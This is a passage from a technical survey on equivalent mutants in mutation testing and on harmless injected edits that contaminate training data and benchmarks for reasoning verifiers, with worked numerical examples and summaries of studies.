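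The published scores are averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, which makes it hard to see how many equivalent mutants each detector missed. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall. Each cell gives the number of equivalent mutants the detector caught, then the number of non-equivalent mutants it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Java (249 equivalent, 1,401 not) | C (453 equivalent, 91 not) |
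|---|---|---|
| UniXCoder, fine-tuned | 160 caught, 9 wrong | 424 caught, 9 wrong |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | 169 caught, 32 wrong | 438 caught, 11 wrong |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, prompted | 88 caught, 187 wrong | 74 caught, 4 wrong |
| GPT-4, prompted | 23 caught, 24 wrong | 23 caught, 2 wrong |

The fine-tuned models did far better. UniXCoder, which has only 110 million parameters, had the best average score for Java, and CodeT5+ had the best for C. But UniXCoder still missed 89 of the 249 equivalent Java mutants, or 36%. GPT-4 classified almost every mutant as "not equivalent", so it did very badly on C, where most of the mutants were equivalent.

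These results are a poor guide to what language models can do now. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and the prompt told models to answer only "yes" or "no", so they couldn't work through the code first. Current models can reason about the code or run it before they answer.

The fine-tuned models may also have scored better here than they would elsewhere. Shu and colleagues split the mutants at random, so the training and test halves contain different mutants of the same few dozen programs. A detector could learn facts about those programs that wouldn't help with new ones. And 83% of the C mutants were equivalent, a very different proportion from what a mutation tool normally produces.

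Compiler comparison performed very poorly in the study by Shu and colleagues, who counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer. The result is a fair warning about using the method on isolated code snippets, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results on programs that compile.

Shu and colleagues also examined 129 mistakes by the best detectors. In 37 cases, the model mishandled an operator that changes a variable as a side effect, such as `--`. In 33, it misjudged how much two comparisons overlap, for example when `==` replaced `>=`. In another 32, it needed to remember a fact established earlier in the same function. This last kind of mistake would also matter when checking reasoning steps.

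### The equivalence checker in Meta's system

Meta's system, ACH, plants privacy bugs so that it can write tests to catch them. Foster and colleagues had the same language model do all three stages of the work:

1. The model plants a bug, and the system keeps the mutant if it compiles and passes the existing tests.
2. The model compares the two versions. It answers "yes" if they always do the same thing. Otherwise, it answers "no" and has to explain how their behaviour could differ.
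3. For mutants that it judged different, the model tries to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

Foster and colleagues compared the second stage's answers with their own judgements of 381 mutants. When they counted unclear answers as "equivalent", precision was 0.79 and recall was 0.47, so about four in five flagged mutants were equivalent, but the checker missed more than half of the equivalent ones. When they left unclear answers out, precision rose to 0.97 and recall fell to 0.44.

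In many of the mutants the system missed, the model had only added a misleading comment. When the system strips out added comments and removes any mutant whose text then matches the original, its precision is 0.95 and its recall 0.96.

The improvement is weak evidence of the model's ability to judge programs. The later figures also include credit for mutants that are identical to the original, which any text comparison would catch. Foster and colleagues attribute the good results mostly to the mutants, which tended to be either obviously different or obviously equivalent.

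The third stage provides much firmer evidence than the second. The checker judged 4,660 mutants to be different from the original, and the system went on to produce 571 tests, each of which proves that a mutant isn't equivalent. That is only about one test for every eight candidates. The rest could be equivalent, or the model may just have failed to write a good enough test. (The tests were useful in their own right. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 of them and accepted 73%.)

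### Which mistake costs more

A detector can wrongly flag a mutant that a test could kill, or it can miss an equivalent one. Straubinger and colleagues explain that testers worry more about the first mistake, because throwing away a killable mutant may hide a gap in the tests. Missing an equivalent mutant wastes somebody's time, or just computing power at Meta, where engineers see a mutant only after a test has killed it. Foster and colleagues therefore prefer high precision to high recall.

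For someone building a verifier's training data, by contrast, missing an equivalent mutant is worse than discarding a real error. The missed mutant becomes a correct example labelled as incorrect, while discarding a real error loses only one example, which a model can easily replace.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 edits, of which 60 are equivalent and 940 are real errors, so the contamination rate is 6%. A cautious detector catches half of the equivalents and wrongly flags 1% of the real errors. An aggressive one catches 95% of the equivalents but also flags 30% of the real errors:

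| Detector | Equivalents discarded | Real errors discarded | Precision | Contamination of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 of 60 | 9 of 940 | 77% | 3.1% |
| Aggressive | 57 of 60 | 282 of 940 | 17% | 0.5% |

A tester would find the aggressive detector useless because five out of six of its flags are wrong, but it is clearly the better of the two for training data. The developer would have to generate about 1,500 edits instead of 1,040 to end up with 1,000 examples, which is worth doing to cut the contamination rate by a factor of six.

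By the same calculation, methods that flag only what they can prove don't clean a dataset very well by themselves. Compiler comparison would reduce the 6% to 4.3% with a recall of 30%, and to 5.7% with the 5% recall that Kushigian and colleagues measured on Java.

Precision matters again if the developer keeps the flagged edits and relabels them as correct. The aggressive detector would add 282 buggy programs and 57 correct ones to the examples labelled correct. Relabelling is safe only if the original program was correct and there is proof that the edited program is equivalent to it, such as matching compiled code.

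### What aggressive filtering throws away

Discarding edits freely also removes real errors that the detector mistakes for harmless edits. These will tend to be the subtle errors, and the contamination rate doesn't measure their loss.

Kushigian and colleagues describe a trade-off in which mutants that challenge a test suite more are also more likely to be equivalent. Changing the condition `a < b` to `a >= b` always reverses the result, so almost any test will detect the mutant, and it is rarely equivalent. Changing it to `a != b` affects the result only when `a` is greater than `b`. This mutant is a much better challenge, but in a loop that counts up to `b`, `a` never exceeds `b` and the mutant is equivalent. Yao and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier, with the operators that change comparisons producing both stubborn and equivalent mutants.

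Some mutation tools deal with this by avoiding the narrow changes. PIT, for example, turns `<` into `>=` and never into `!=`. This reduces the number of equivalent mutants, but it also removes some of the mutants that are hardest for tests to catch.

Aggressive filtering could remove most of the subtle errors from a verifier's training data. Suppose that 100 of the 940 real errors are subtle, and that the aggressive detector wrongly flags 80 of these and 202 of the other 840, for the same total of 282 as before. Subtle errors would then fall from about 11% of the real errors to 3%. The labels would be cleaner, but the data would contain few of the boundary mistakes that the verifier most needs to learn to catch.

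A developer can keep more of the real errors by looking for a killing test that reflects the specification before discarding any edits. The developer can then remove the edits that compiler comparison or a solver proves equivalent, and use the aggressive detector only on those still unsettled. A solver or a test-writing model is most useful for edits like `age > 18`, where one well-chosen input can prove the error.

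## How to check that an injected reasoning error is a real error

In mutation testing, when a test fails on the altered code, anyone can rerun it to confirm that the change was a real error. A reasoning step has no test suite, so people who build training data for verifiers use substitutes. Some check how the edit affects the final answer. Others use a program or another model to check whether the edited step is still correct.

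Some pipelines don't check whether an injected error is real. *StructReward*, for example, trains a model to find the edited step and to pick the correct version when shown both in random order. If n is an integer and the edit changes "n is at most 3" to "n is less than 4", both versions are correct and the second task has no right answer.

### Does the final answer change?

The simplest filter keeps an edit only if the solution now ends in a wrong answer. The editor has to carry the error through to the end, because changing only one step usually leaves the stated answer unchanged.

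Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used such a filter when making flawed solutions to test weak models as checkers. A larger model inserts a wrong answer partway through a solution and carries it through to the conclusion, changing as little else as possible. The filter keeps the result if the answer changes coherently, the length stays within 15% of the original, and the text contains no giveaway words such as "error".

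If the original answer was right and the problem has only one right answer, a changed answer proves that the new solution contains an error, but not that the error is in the edited step. Suppose the task is to compute 7 × 8 + 4. A model told to produce a wrong answer might change "7 × 8 = 56" to "8 × 7 = 56" and then write "so the total is 61". The solution is wrong, but the edited step is right, so labelling that step "incorrect" creates a mislabelled negative.

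The filter also discards real errors that leave the final answer unchanged, such as two mistakes that cancel out, or crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. This happens most when there are few possible answers, as on a true-or-false question, where faulty reasoning has a good chance of reaching the correct answer.

Some kinds of error rarely change the answer. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) damages solutions to grade-school problems in seven ways, including arithmetic slips, unsupported jumps and reasoning with no content. A jump to a true conclusion doesn't affect the answer, so a filter that keeps only errors that change the answer would leave such a dataset with plenty of slips but few gaps in the argument.

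### Can a solver still finish the problem?

Another approach is to test the edited step with rollouts, which are repeated attempts to complete the solution from that step. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based a self-play critic on this test.

Two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model play against each other. The "sneaky generator" rewrites correct steps to introduce errors that are hard to notice. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, then writes a short critique ending in a verdict. Both start by learning from the human labels in PRM800K. The generator learns from pairs of correct and incorrect steps that follow the same partial solution, and the critic from about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts match the labels.

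The game then works like this:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a solution that reaches the right answer, and the pipeline picks one of its steps at random.
2. The generator chooses one of five error types and rewrites the step.
3. The solver completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the edited one.
4. The edit counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the edited one.
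5. The critic judges the edits that pass. If it catches the error, it gains a point and the generator loses one. If it misses the error, the points go the other way.

At first, 21.5% of the generator's edits passed the test. After two rounds of training, 33.6% did. Among the edits that passed, the share that fooled the original critic rose from 20.6% to 30.3%. The share of all edits that both passed the test and fooled the critic therefore rose from about 4% to about 10%.

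The generator's training data includes edits that failed the test, as examples of what to avoid. When Chen and colleagues left these out, nothing penalised the generator for harmless edits, and only 12.1% of its edits passed, a lower share than before self-play training.

The 78.5% of early edits that failed the test were not necessarily harmless. An edit fails if the solver reaches the right answer even once, which it may do by correcting the error. Suppose the solver makes eight independent attempts and corrects an error in one attempt out of five. All eight attempts give a wrong answer with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the test discards this real error about 83% of the time. An edit can also fail because the solver did poorly with the original step.

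*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* offers a partial fix in which a language model reads each successful completion and no longer counts it as a success if a later step corrects the one under test. This check will matter more as solvers improve. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes training a model on solutions that begin with a deliberate error and rewarding it for reaching the right answer anyway. With a solver trained this way, the test would discard even more real errors.

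Passing the test doesn't prove that a step is wrong, either. A correct step is unlikely to pass by chance, since a solver that succeeds half the time after a correct edit would fail all eight attempts only 0.4% of the time. The bigger risk is a correct step that leads the solver into work it can't finish. Suppose the problem is to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the original step groups them into 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The edited step adds them one at a time, starting with 1 + 2 = 3. That is correct, but a weak solver might make a mistake in the remaining 98 additions on every attempt.

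Chen and colleagues don't report having people check the edits that passed, so the contamination rate is unknown. The critic did improve, though. They tested it on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps from three sets of human-labelled solutions: PRM800K, ProcessBench (solutions from 12 different models) and DeltaBench (long solutions from reasoning models). The first three columns give the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of errors caught:

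| Critic | ProcessBench | DeltaBench | PRM800K | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70.8% | 54.9% | 71.0% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| After one round | 76.8% | 58.8% | 72.8% | 59.4% | 86.1% |
| After two rounds | 77.7% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

After one round, the critic wrongly rejected about 41% of the correct steps from PRM800K, up from 32%. Mislabelled negatives could have caused the rise, but the critic may just have become stricter in general on that dataset. On DeltaBench, it accepted 68.4% of correct steps after the first round, up from 45.9%, and after the second round its rate of wrong rejections on PRM800K fell below the original 32%.

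Chen and colleagues also had the critic check each step as a solver wrote it, and let the solver retry a rejected step up to five times. With Qwen2.5-32B as the solver and a majority vote over five solutions, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 82.0% to 85.2%. On the 2024 AIME, a harder contest, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, or from five of the 30 problems to seven.

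### Does the step still follow from the earlier ones?

A program can sometimes check the edited step itself instead of its consequences. Chi and Wang do this for symbolic logic, where every statement is true or false and every rule is explicit.

Chi and Wang start from a conclusion and work backwards, choosing rules that would support it, until they reach basic facts. A prover, a program that checks logical deductions, confirms that each step follows. They then corrupt one step with a type of error that suits the rule used there. For example, under a rule that exactly one of two statements is true, if the first is false, the second must be true, but the corrupted step makes the second false. The prover recomputes the later steps to match. Finally, they turn both versions into English, using the same story and the same meaning for each symbol.

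For seven of the eleven error types, the prover tests whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the original facts and the earlier steps. If it does, the pipeline discards the edit. A conclusion that doesn't follow is definitely unsupported, at least in its symbolic form, though it could still be true. The test works only if the earlier steps are consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. Chi and Wang can assume this consistency because they corrupt only chains that the prover has already verified.

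The other four types are structural errors, whose conclusions may be true:

| Structural error | Examples among the 20,000 in the training set |
|---|---|
| Using a rule in the wrong direction | 1,299 |
| Repeating a step | 1,185 |
| Circular support between steps | 946 |
| Skipping a necessary step | 869 |

Testing whether the conclusion follows would discard many errors of these four types. The pipeline instead checks that the step breaks the intended direction or order of the argument. The four types make up 21.5% of the training set, and for those examples the label "incorrect" doesn't mean that the conclusion is false or can't be derived.

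One of Chi and Wang's examples is about a baker called Monkey Buns. In the correct version, the solver first works out that he makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The corrupted version skips the first step. But the facts and rules that prove the skipped step are all still available, so the conclusion is still derivable. Taken literally, Chi and Wang's definition of a valid step would therefore count the corrupted step as valid.

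The rest of the corrupted solution is identical to the correct one, including the true conclusion that Monkey Buns never took over the family bakery. Chi and Wang label the first corrupted step and everything after it as negative, so three true, derivable steps are labelled "incorrect" because the solver skipped a line. A strict teacher might take off a mark for the gap, but it's hard to justify marking the last two steps wrong.

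Chi and Wang used the resulting PRMs to choose the best of eight solutions on seven logic benchmarks. Choosing with the trained model instead of the untrained one raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The best competing PRMs reached 57.5% and 61.0%. On ProcessBench's mathematics problems, training raised the Llama model's score for finding errors from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, a large gain but still a poor score. They did not compare these PRMs with one trained on unchecked edits, so the results don't show how much the check contributed.

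The method works best where the reasoning has an explicit logical form, and its templates limit the variety of errors it can produce. The prover checks the symbols before they are translated into English, so it can't catch a translation that changes what a step means.

### Asking another model

Most reasoning isn't in symbolic form, so many pipelines use a language model to check whether an edit is really wrong. If the edited claim comes with evidence, the model can check whether the evidence contradicts it. *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrupts factual claims that depend on several pieces of evidence, and keeps an edited claim only if it contradicts that evidence. This is stricter than keeping every claim that the evidence fails to support, which may include true claims that the evidence doesn't mention.

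Zhu and colleagues used the data to train models that correct false claims. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, a small Llama model scored 0.34 when trained on filtered data and 0.25 without the filters. The filters raised another model's score by only 0.02. This is weak evidence for the contradiction check, because Zhu and colleagues turned it off together with other filters, such as the one for fluency. GPT-4o mini also ran the pipeline, so it may have scored the kind of data it had accepted too highly.

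For mathematics, the judge can use a known solution. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) gave GPT-5 mini competition problems with their solutions and had it write plausible but false versions of the theorems. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed every version, but a second researcher checked 100 of them and found one that was possibly true. With a sample of that size, the real rate of such statements could be as high as about 5%. Every model in the study tried to prove that theorem, which the benchmark counts as accepting a false statement.

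*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar process for research papers. The false version of a theorem is based on the abstract of the paper it comes from. A reviewing model then reads the full paper and discards the altered theorem if it is no longer clearly false. This check helps because details that make an altered statement true are easy to miss in an abstract.

A judge can also give a score instead of a yes or no. Han and colleagues have a model rate every solution, damaged or not, on five scales, such as calculation correctness and how well the steps fit together. A harmless edit can then get a high score even though the editor meant to introduce an error. But Han and colleagues also train their reward model to rank solutions to the same problem against each other. If the original always ranks above the edited version, the reward model will still learn to score the harmless edit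 lower.

Keeping an edit only if several judges all call it wrong removes more correct edits than using one judge, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose 60 of 1,000 edits are correct, and each of two judges wrongly calls 10% of correct edits errors. If their mistakes are independent, on average fewer than one of the 60 will be kept. If half of each judge's mistakes come from a shared misunderstanding, about three will be kept.

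In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote programming tasks and programs to solve them, and the programs' output became the answer key. In the first round of one run, the key contained the misreading in all 431 of the relevant tasks that could be checked. Running the code didn't reveal the error, because the code contained the same misreading.

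When the model trained on its own answer key, it answered test questions about "at most" correctly no more than 3% of the time. With a key based on programs from a copy of the model that didn't misread the phrase, accuracy rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. So a judge should at least come from a different model family than the editor, though that doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

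More rounds of review by the same system may not help. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that passed several rounds of an AI system's own checks. A person caught them by constructing counterexamples.

### Proving the error

The strongest evidence that an injected error is real is a proof that the edited statement is false. Proof assistants such as Lean can check every line of such a proof if it is written in a formal language. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes trying to prove the negations of statements that its prover can't solve.

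*VeriLogic* (2026) tries to prove both a statement and its negation. In one example, the statement is that someone called Elian has bad taste. The premises imply that he is experienced, and they state that he is sophisticated and that an experienced person like him can't both be sophisticated and lack refinement. So he doesn't lack refinement. Since he either lacks refinement or has good taste, he has good taste, and he can't have both good and bad taste. This proves the negation, so the statement is false. If neither proof had succeeded, the result would have been "unknown".

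These three results suggest keeping an edited step as a negative example if Lean accepts a proof of its negation, relabeling it as correct if Lean accepts a proof of the step itself, and leaving it out of the training data otherwise. *Maestro* (2026), a system for writing formal proofs, similarly accepts that a statement is false only if it has a checked proof of the exact negation or a checked counterexample. It rejects the claim that the statement is false if the proposed counterexample is invalid, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) points out that an unsuccessful search for a counterexample is also inconclusive.

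Formal tools can also label each step of a whole solution, so no errors need to be injected. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FoVer, in which language models write solutions in a formal language and the tools Z3 and Isabelle check each step. Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", and a solver claims that C follows from B and "if A then B". Z3 searches for a counterexample and finds one in which A and B are true but C is false. The step is therefore wrong, even though C does follow from the full set of premises.

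FoVer's 40,000 labelled steps also improved PRMs on ordinary written mathematics. On ProcessBench, the Llama-based PRM's score for telling correct steps from errors rose from 67.4 to 77.3, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But training on such exact labels may have made it too strict. In a problem about an integer x, one solution rounded an upper limit of 5.444… to 5.44. This makes no difference because x is 5 either way, but the PRM lowered that step's score from 1.00 to 0.68.

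*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to proofs in ordinary language. A model writes each step in both English and Lean. If a Lean step fails, a second model classifies the failure as an error in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. The pipeline labels the first failing step and all later ones "incorrect".

In an audit of these labels, Claude Opus 5 judged a sample of the proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the 35.8% of incorrect proofs whose first failure was in the formalisation, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction. In each of the two largest remaining categories, which together contain about half of the remaining errors, the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

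Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that most of these are correct steps whose Lean version failed for formal reasons. Lean worked correctly, but the pipeline treated a failed proof as proof that the step was false. Although the judge may have missed some real errors, a contamination rate anywhere near 43% is much higher than the rates for unchecked edits to code.

Even an accepted proof covers only the formal statement, which may not match the original. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a check in which one model translates the Lean statement back into English, as literally as possible, and another compares the result with the source. Such comparisons can reject correct rewordings. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Lean proved that 4 of 54 rejected translations were equivalent to ones that human reviewers had accepted.

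Proving a statement may also fail to reveal an error in the reason given for it. *FaithSieve* (2026) warns that a strong prover may prove a result in a different way and bypass a local mistake in the original proof. For example, Lean can easily prove that 16/64 equals 1/4, but crossing out the sixes is still an invalid way to get that answer.

### Every check applied to "n is less than 4"

The solution to the problem about squares below 10 concludes that n is at most 3, so the answer is three. Here is what each check should do with two edits to that conclusion:

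| Check | "n is less than 4" (correct) | "n is at most 4" (real error) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer change | discards it, since the answer is still three | keeps it, since the answer becomes four |
| Repeated completion | discards it once any attempt reaches three | keeps it unless an attempt notices that 4² is 16 |
| Derivability from n² < 10 | discards it | also discards it |
| Careful model judge | discards it | keeps it |
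| Formal proof | discards it | keeps it, with 4 as the counterexample |

(Chi and Wang's program handles only true-or-false statements, so the third row assumes a version that can do arithmetic.)

The derivability check discards the real error because any positive integer whose square is below 10 is indeed at most 4. The edited step is wrong only as a description of which integers qualify, but the solution uses it that way. The check can catch the error only if the formal version states that a positive integer's square is below 10 exactly when the integer is at most 4. The last row assumes this wording.

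Each of the checks can also mistake the correct edit for an error. An editor that has to produce a wrong answer might write "n is less than 4, so there are four", and the answer filter would keep the edit because of the mistake that follows it. A weak solver could make the same mistake in every completion. A judge with the misreading that Chauhan and colleagues studied would take "at most 3" to mean only 1 and 2. If it compared the two versions, it would conclude that the edit had added 3 and confirm it as an error.

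A single missing fact can make a formal check fail here. If the Lean translation treats n as any positive number instead of an integer, then 3.5 is a counterexample, because it is less than 4 but its square is 12.25. Lean would then accept a proof that the edited step is wrong.

A pipeline can catch this by running the same check on the original step. If n can be any positive number, Lean can also disprove the original step, "n is at most 3", because 3.1 is more than 3 but its square is only 9.61. A check that rejects a step known to be correct can't be trusted on the edited step. The self-play critic's test includes this safeguard. It counts the solver's failures from the edited step only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step.

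## How equivalent mutants distort test scores and verifier benchmarks

Testers score a test suite by the share of mutants it kills, and developers often score a verifier by the share of injected errors it flags. Harmless edits distort both scores. On a single program, unrecognised equivalent mutants lower every test suite's score by the same proportion, so the ranking of the suites doesn't change. In a verifier benchmark, however, harmless edits can make a worse verifier score higher than a better one.

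### The mutation score

The mutation score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Suppose a tool makes 100 mutants, 10 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 81. The true score is 81/90, or 90%. A tester who hasn't looked for equivalent mutants will divide by 100 instead, and one who assumes that every survivor is equivalent will divide by 81:

| Survivors the tester writes off as equivalent | Score |
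|---|---|
| None | 81/100 = 81% |
| 10 | 81/90 = 90% |
| All 19 | 81/81 = 100% |

Unrecognised equivalent mutants therefore make the tests look worse than they are. Classifying too many surviving mutants as equivalent has the opposite effect, as in the last row, where the tests get a perfect score despite missing nine real errors.

The score depends only on how many surviving mutants the tester dismisses as equivalent, not on which ones. A tester who dismissed the nine real errors and one equivalent mutant would also get the correct score of 90%, despite having ignored every known gap in the tests.

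If nobody removes the equivalent mutants, no test suite can score above 90% here. Shu and colleagues point out that this ceiling can lead developers to doubt adequate tests.

Equivalent mutants lower the maximum score equally for every test suite run on the same mutants, so they don't change how the suites rank. Comparisons between programs are less reliable. In the Code Defenders games, the students' tests killed 95.3% of the mutants of the class Options and 90.4% of those of Lift. Excluding the mutants estimated to be equivalent, the scores are 97.2% and 97.9%. The tests for Lift looked worse only because a larger share of its mutants were equivalent.

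### Mutants that die together

Mutation scores can also be too high because one easy test kills many mutants. Mutant A subsumes mutant B if at least one test kills A and every test that kills A also kills B, which makes B redundant. Duplicate mutants are a special case in which each subsumes the other.

The function `larger` returns `a if a > b else b`. A tool could replace its comparison in seven ways:

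| Replacement for `a > b` | Does the input 2, 1 kill it? | Does the input 1, 2 kill it? |
|---|---|---|
| `a >= b` | no | no |
| `a == b` | yes | no |
| always false | yes | no |
| `a != b` | no | yes |
| always true | no | yes |
| `a < b` | yes | yes |
| `a <= b` | yes | yes |

The first mutant is equivalent and the other six are killable. A tester who tries only the input 2, 1 kills four of the six, for a score of 67%. But the function has only two cases to test, a larger and b larger, and the tester has checked just one of them.

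If the tool then adds ten mutants that crash on every input, the same single test kills those too, and the score rises to 14/16, or 88%. Pitest's *Less is more*, a blog post about the Java tool PIT, warns that enabling more mutation operators can raise the score in this way.

In *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants* (2016), Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues measured the effect with a stricter score. It counts only dominator mutants, which no other mutant subsumes, and only one from each group of duplicates. In `larger`, that leaves two mutants, such as "always false" and "always true", so the single test has a dominator score of 50%.

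The researchers used seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. The programs had an average of about 4,850 mutants each, of which only 41 were dominators. The researchers built small test suites that killed every killable mutant produced by a standard shortlist of mutation operators, then scored those suites against all the mutants. The mutation scores were above 90% for every program, but the dominator scores were between 63% and 79%. On one program, the tests had a mutation score of 97% and a dominator score of 67%.

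The true dominator scores may be slightly lower still, because Kurtz and colleagues treated every mutant that survived their 512 tests as equivalent. Those tests kill more than 99% of the killable mutants, but the few they miss are hard to kill, as dominators usually are.

*On the Utility of Dominator Mutants for Mutation Testing* (Kurtz, 2016) compares the effects of redundant and equivalent mutants. Redundant mutants (the killable ones that aren't dominators) made the mutation score a much worse guide to how complete the tests were, while equivalent mutants hardly affected it. But equivalent mutants added more to the tester's workload, because each one had to be examined separately. In simulations, adding 50 redundant mutants for every dominator increased the work by only 20%, because each new test killed many of them at once.

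Just and Schweiggert (2014), in *Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time*, studied ten Java programs totaling 410,000 lines. They removed subsumed mutants created by changing comparisons and logical conditions, which made up 27% of all mutants. This lowered the score of the developers' tests from 67.9% to 64.4%, and that of automatically generated tests from 54.7% to 48.5%.

Removing the equivalent mutants reversed the order for one program, jaxen. The generated tests scored 64.3% and the developers' tests 55.6% on all the mutants, but 46.1% and 47.1% after the removal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each score covers only the mutants in code that those tests ran.

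Some of the drop in these scores may come from equivalent mutants, which Just and Schweiggert did not subtract. For a `>` comparison, their method keeps only `>=`, `!=` and "always false". In `larger`, the inputs 2, 1 and 1, 2 together kill every mutant except the equivalent one, so the true score is 100% with all seven mutants or with only these three. The raw score, however, falls from 6/7 (86%) to 2/3 (67%). Removing the easy mutants reduces the inflation but increases the share of mutants that are equivalent.

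In *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (2017), Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues removed equivalent and duplicate mutants by comparing compiled code. This made mutation scores up to 18% more accurate for Java and up to 16% for C, depending on how many mutants the tests had killed.

These distortions matter for research because many studies compare testing methods by their mutation scores. In *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment*, Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016) studied larger real-world programs and estimated a more than 60% chance that subsumed mutants would compromise the conclusions of an arbitrary experiment. According to Kurtz, they also found that 68% of recent papers were vulnerable to this problem.

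### When the worse verifier scores higher

A benchmark built from injected errors measures a verifier's recall, which is the share of errors that it flags. Suppose that a share c of the edits is harmless, and that the verifier flags a share f of those. Then

measured recall = (1 − c) × true recall + c × f.

A test suite never kills an equivalent mutant, so for test suites f is always zero and the last term disappears. For verifiers, f can be anything from 0 to 1, and a higher f raises the measured recall even though it means more false rejections. Here are two verifiers on a benchmark where 20% of the edits are harmless:

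| | True recall | Harmless edits flagged | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 90% | 5% | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73% |
| Verifier B | 85% | 50% | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 78% |

Verifier A catches more real errors and makes far fewer false rejections, but verifier B scores five points higher. A perfect verifier would get 80% on this benchmark, and one that flags everything would get 100%.

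These two verifiers tie when 10% of the edits are harmless, and below that the benchmark ranks them correctly. If the true rate for unchecked edits is around 3% to 8%, the benchmark should still rank verifiers correctly when their recall differs a lot, but may not when the difference is small. For example, with 5% harmless edits, verifier A's measured recall is 85.8%. If B's true recall were 88% instead of 85%, its measured recall would be 86.1%, and it would rank above A despite its lower true recall.

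The risk is much greater for benchmarks that keep only the edits existing verifiers miss. Selecting this way raised the contamination rate from 6% to 53% in the example with the better critic.

A developer who knows c and f can calculate the true recall from the measured one. Developers would usually estimate c by checking a random sample of the edits by hand. If 20 edits out of 100 turned out to be harmless, the true share would probably be between 13% and 29%. Those 20 edits would also give a very rough estimate of f.

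### Controls and what they catch

The simplest safeguard is to include unedited correct solutions in the benchmark. Suppose verifier B rejects half of these, just as it rejects half of the harmless edits, while verifier A rejects 5%. Averaging each verifier's measured recall with the share of unedited solutions it accepts gives 84% for A and 64% for B, which correctly ranks A above B.

But a verifier might accept ordinary correct work and still reject harmless edits, perhaps because it has learned to react to unusual wording. If B accepted 95% of the unedited solutions, the averages would be 84% for A and 86.5% for B, and the ranking would be wrong again. Deliberately harmless edits would be a better control, such as changing "n is at most 3" to "n is less than 4" and labelling the result correct.

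Unedited controls work best when each edited solution is paired with its original. PRMBench has 165 fully correct solutions, but a different model wrote them, so they also differ from the edited ones in style. They are not a demanding test either, since one small model got a perfect score on them but only 52.6 out of 100 on the whole benchmark. Song and colleagues' volunteers approved most of the modifications they checked and found that over 98% differed from the original solutions, but an edit that introduces no error would also differ from the original.

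Some benchmarks use a program to make the edits, usually by changing a number. This avoids some of the problems with edits written by a language model, such as a recognisable writing style or changes only to the wording. The program can also keep the new number close to the old one, so that the verifier can't spot the error just because the number looks absurd. But changing a number doesn't always make the work wrong. If a solver writes "let's try n = 17 first" and then abandons the attempt, the solution may still be correct after 17 is changed to 18.

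### The 2026 audit of reasoning judges

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) combined number edits with paired controls to audit CoT-Pass@k, a metric for mathematical reasoning. An older metric, Pass@k, measures whether at least one of a model's k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if a second model, the judge, also approves its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). The judge is therefore a verifier, and the metric's reliability depends on the judge's verdicts.

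The researchers took 720 correctly answered solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, all written by two small Qwen models. A program made four edited copies of each:

- **Middle number:** it changes one number between 40% and 70% of the way through, avoiding any number that appears in the question or the answer.
- **Cut:** it deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the final answer back at the end.
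- **Final answer:** it changes only the final answer.
- **Consistent answer:** it changes the answer to the same wrong number everywhere it appears.

The wrong numbers were all near misses, such as the original number plus one or the original with two digits swapped. Three judges read every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. R1-distill is the judge that the metric's inventors used.

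| Solutions approved | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Middle number | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Cut | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent answer | 25% | 54% | 62% |

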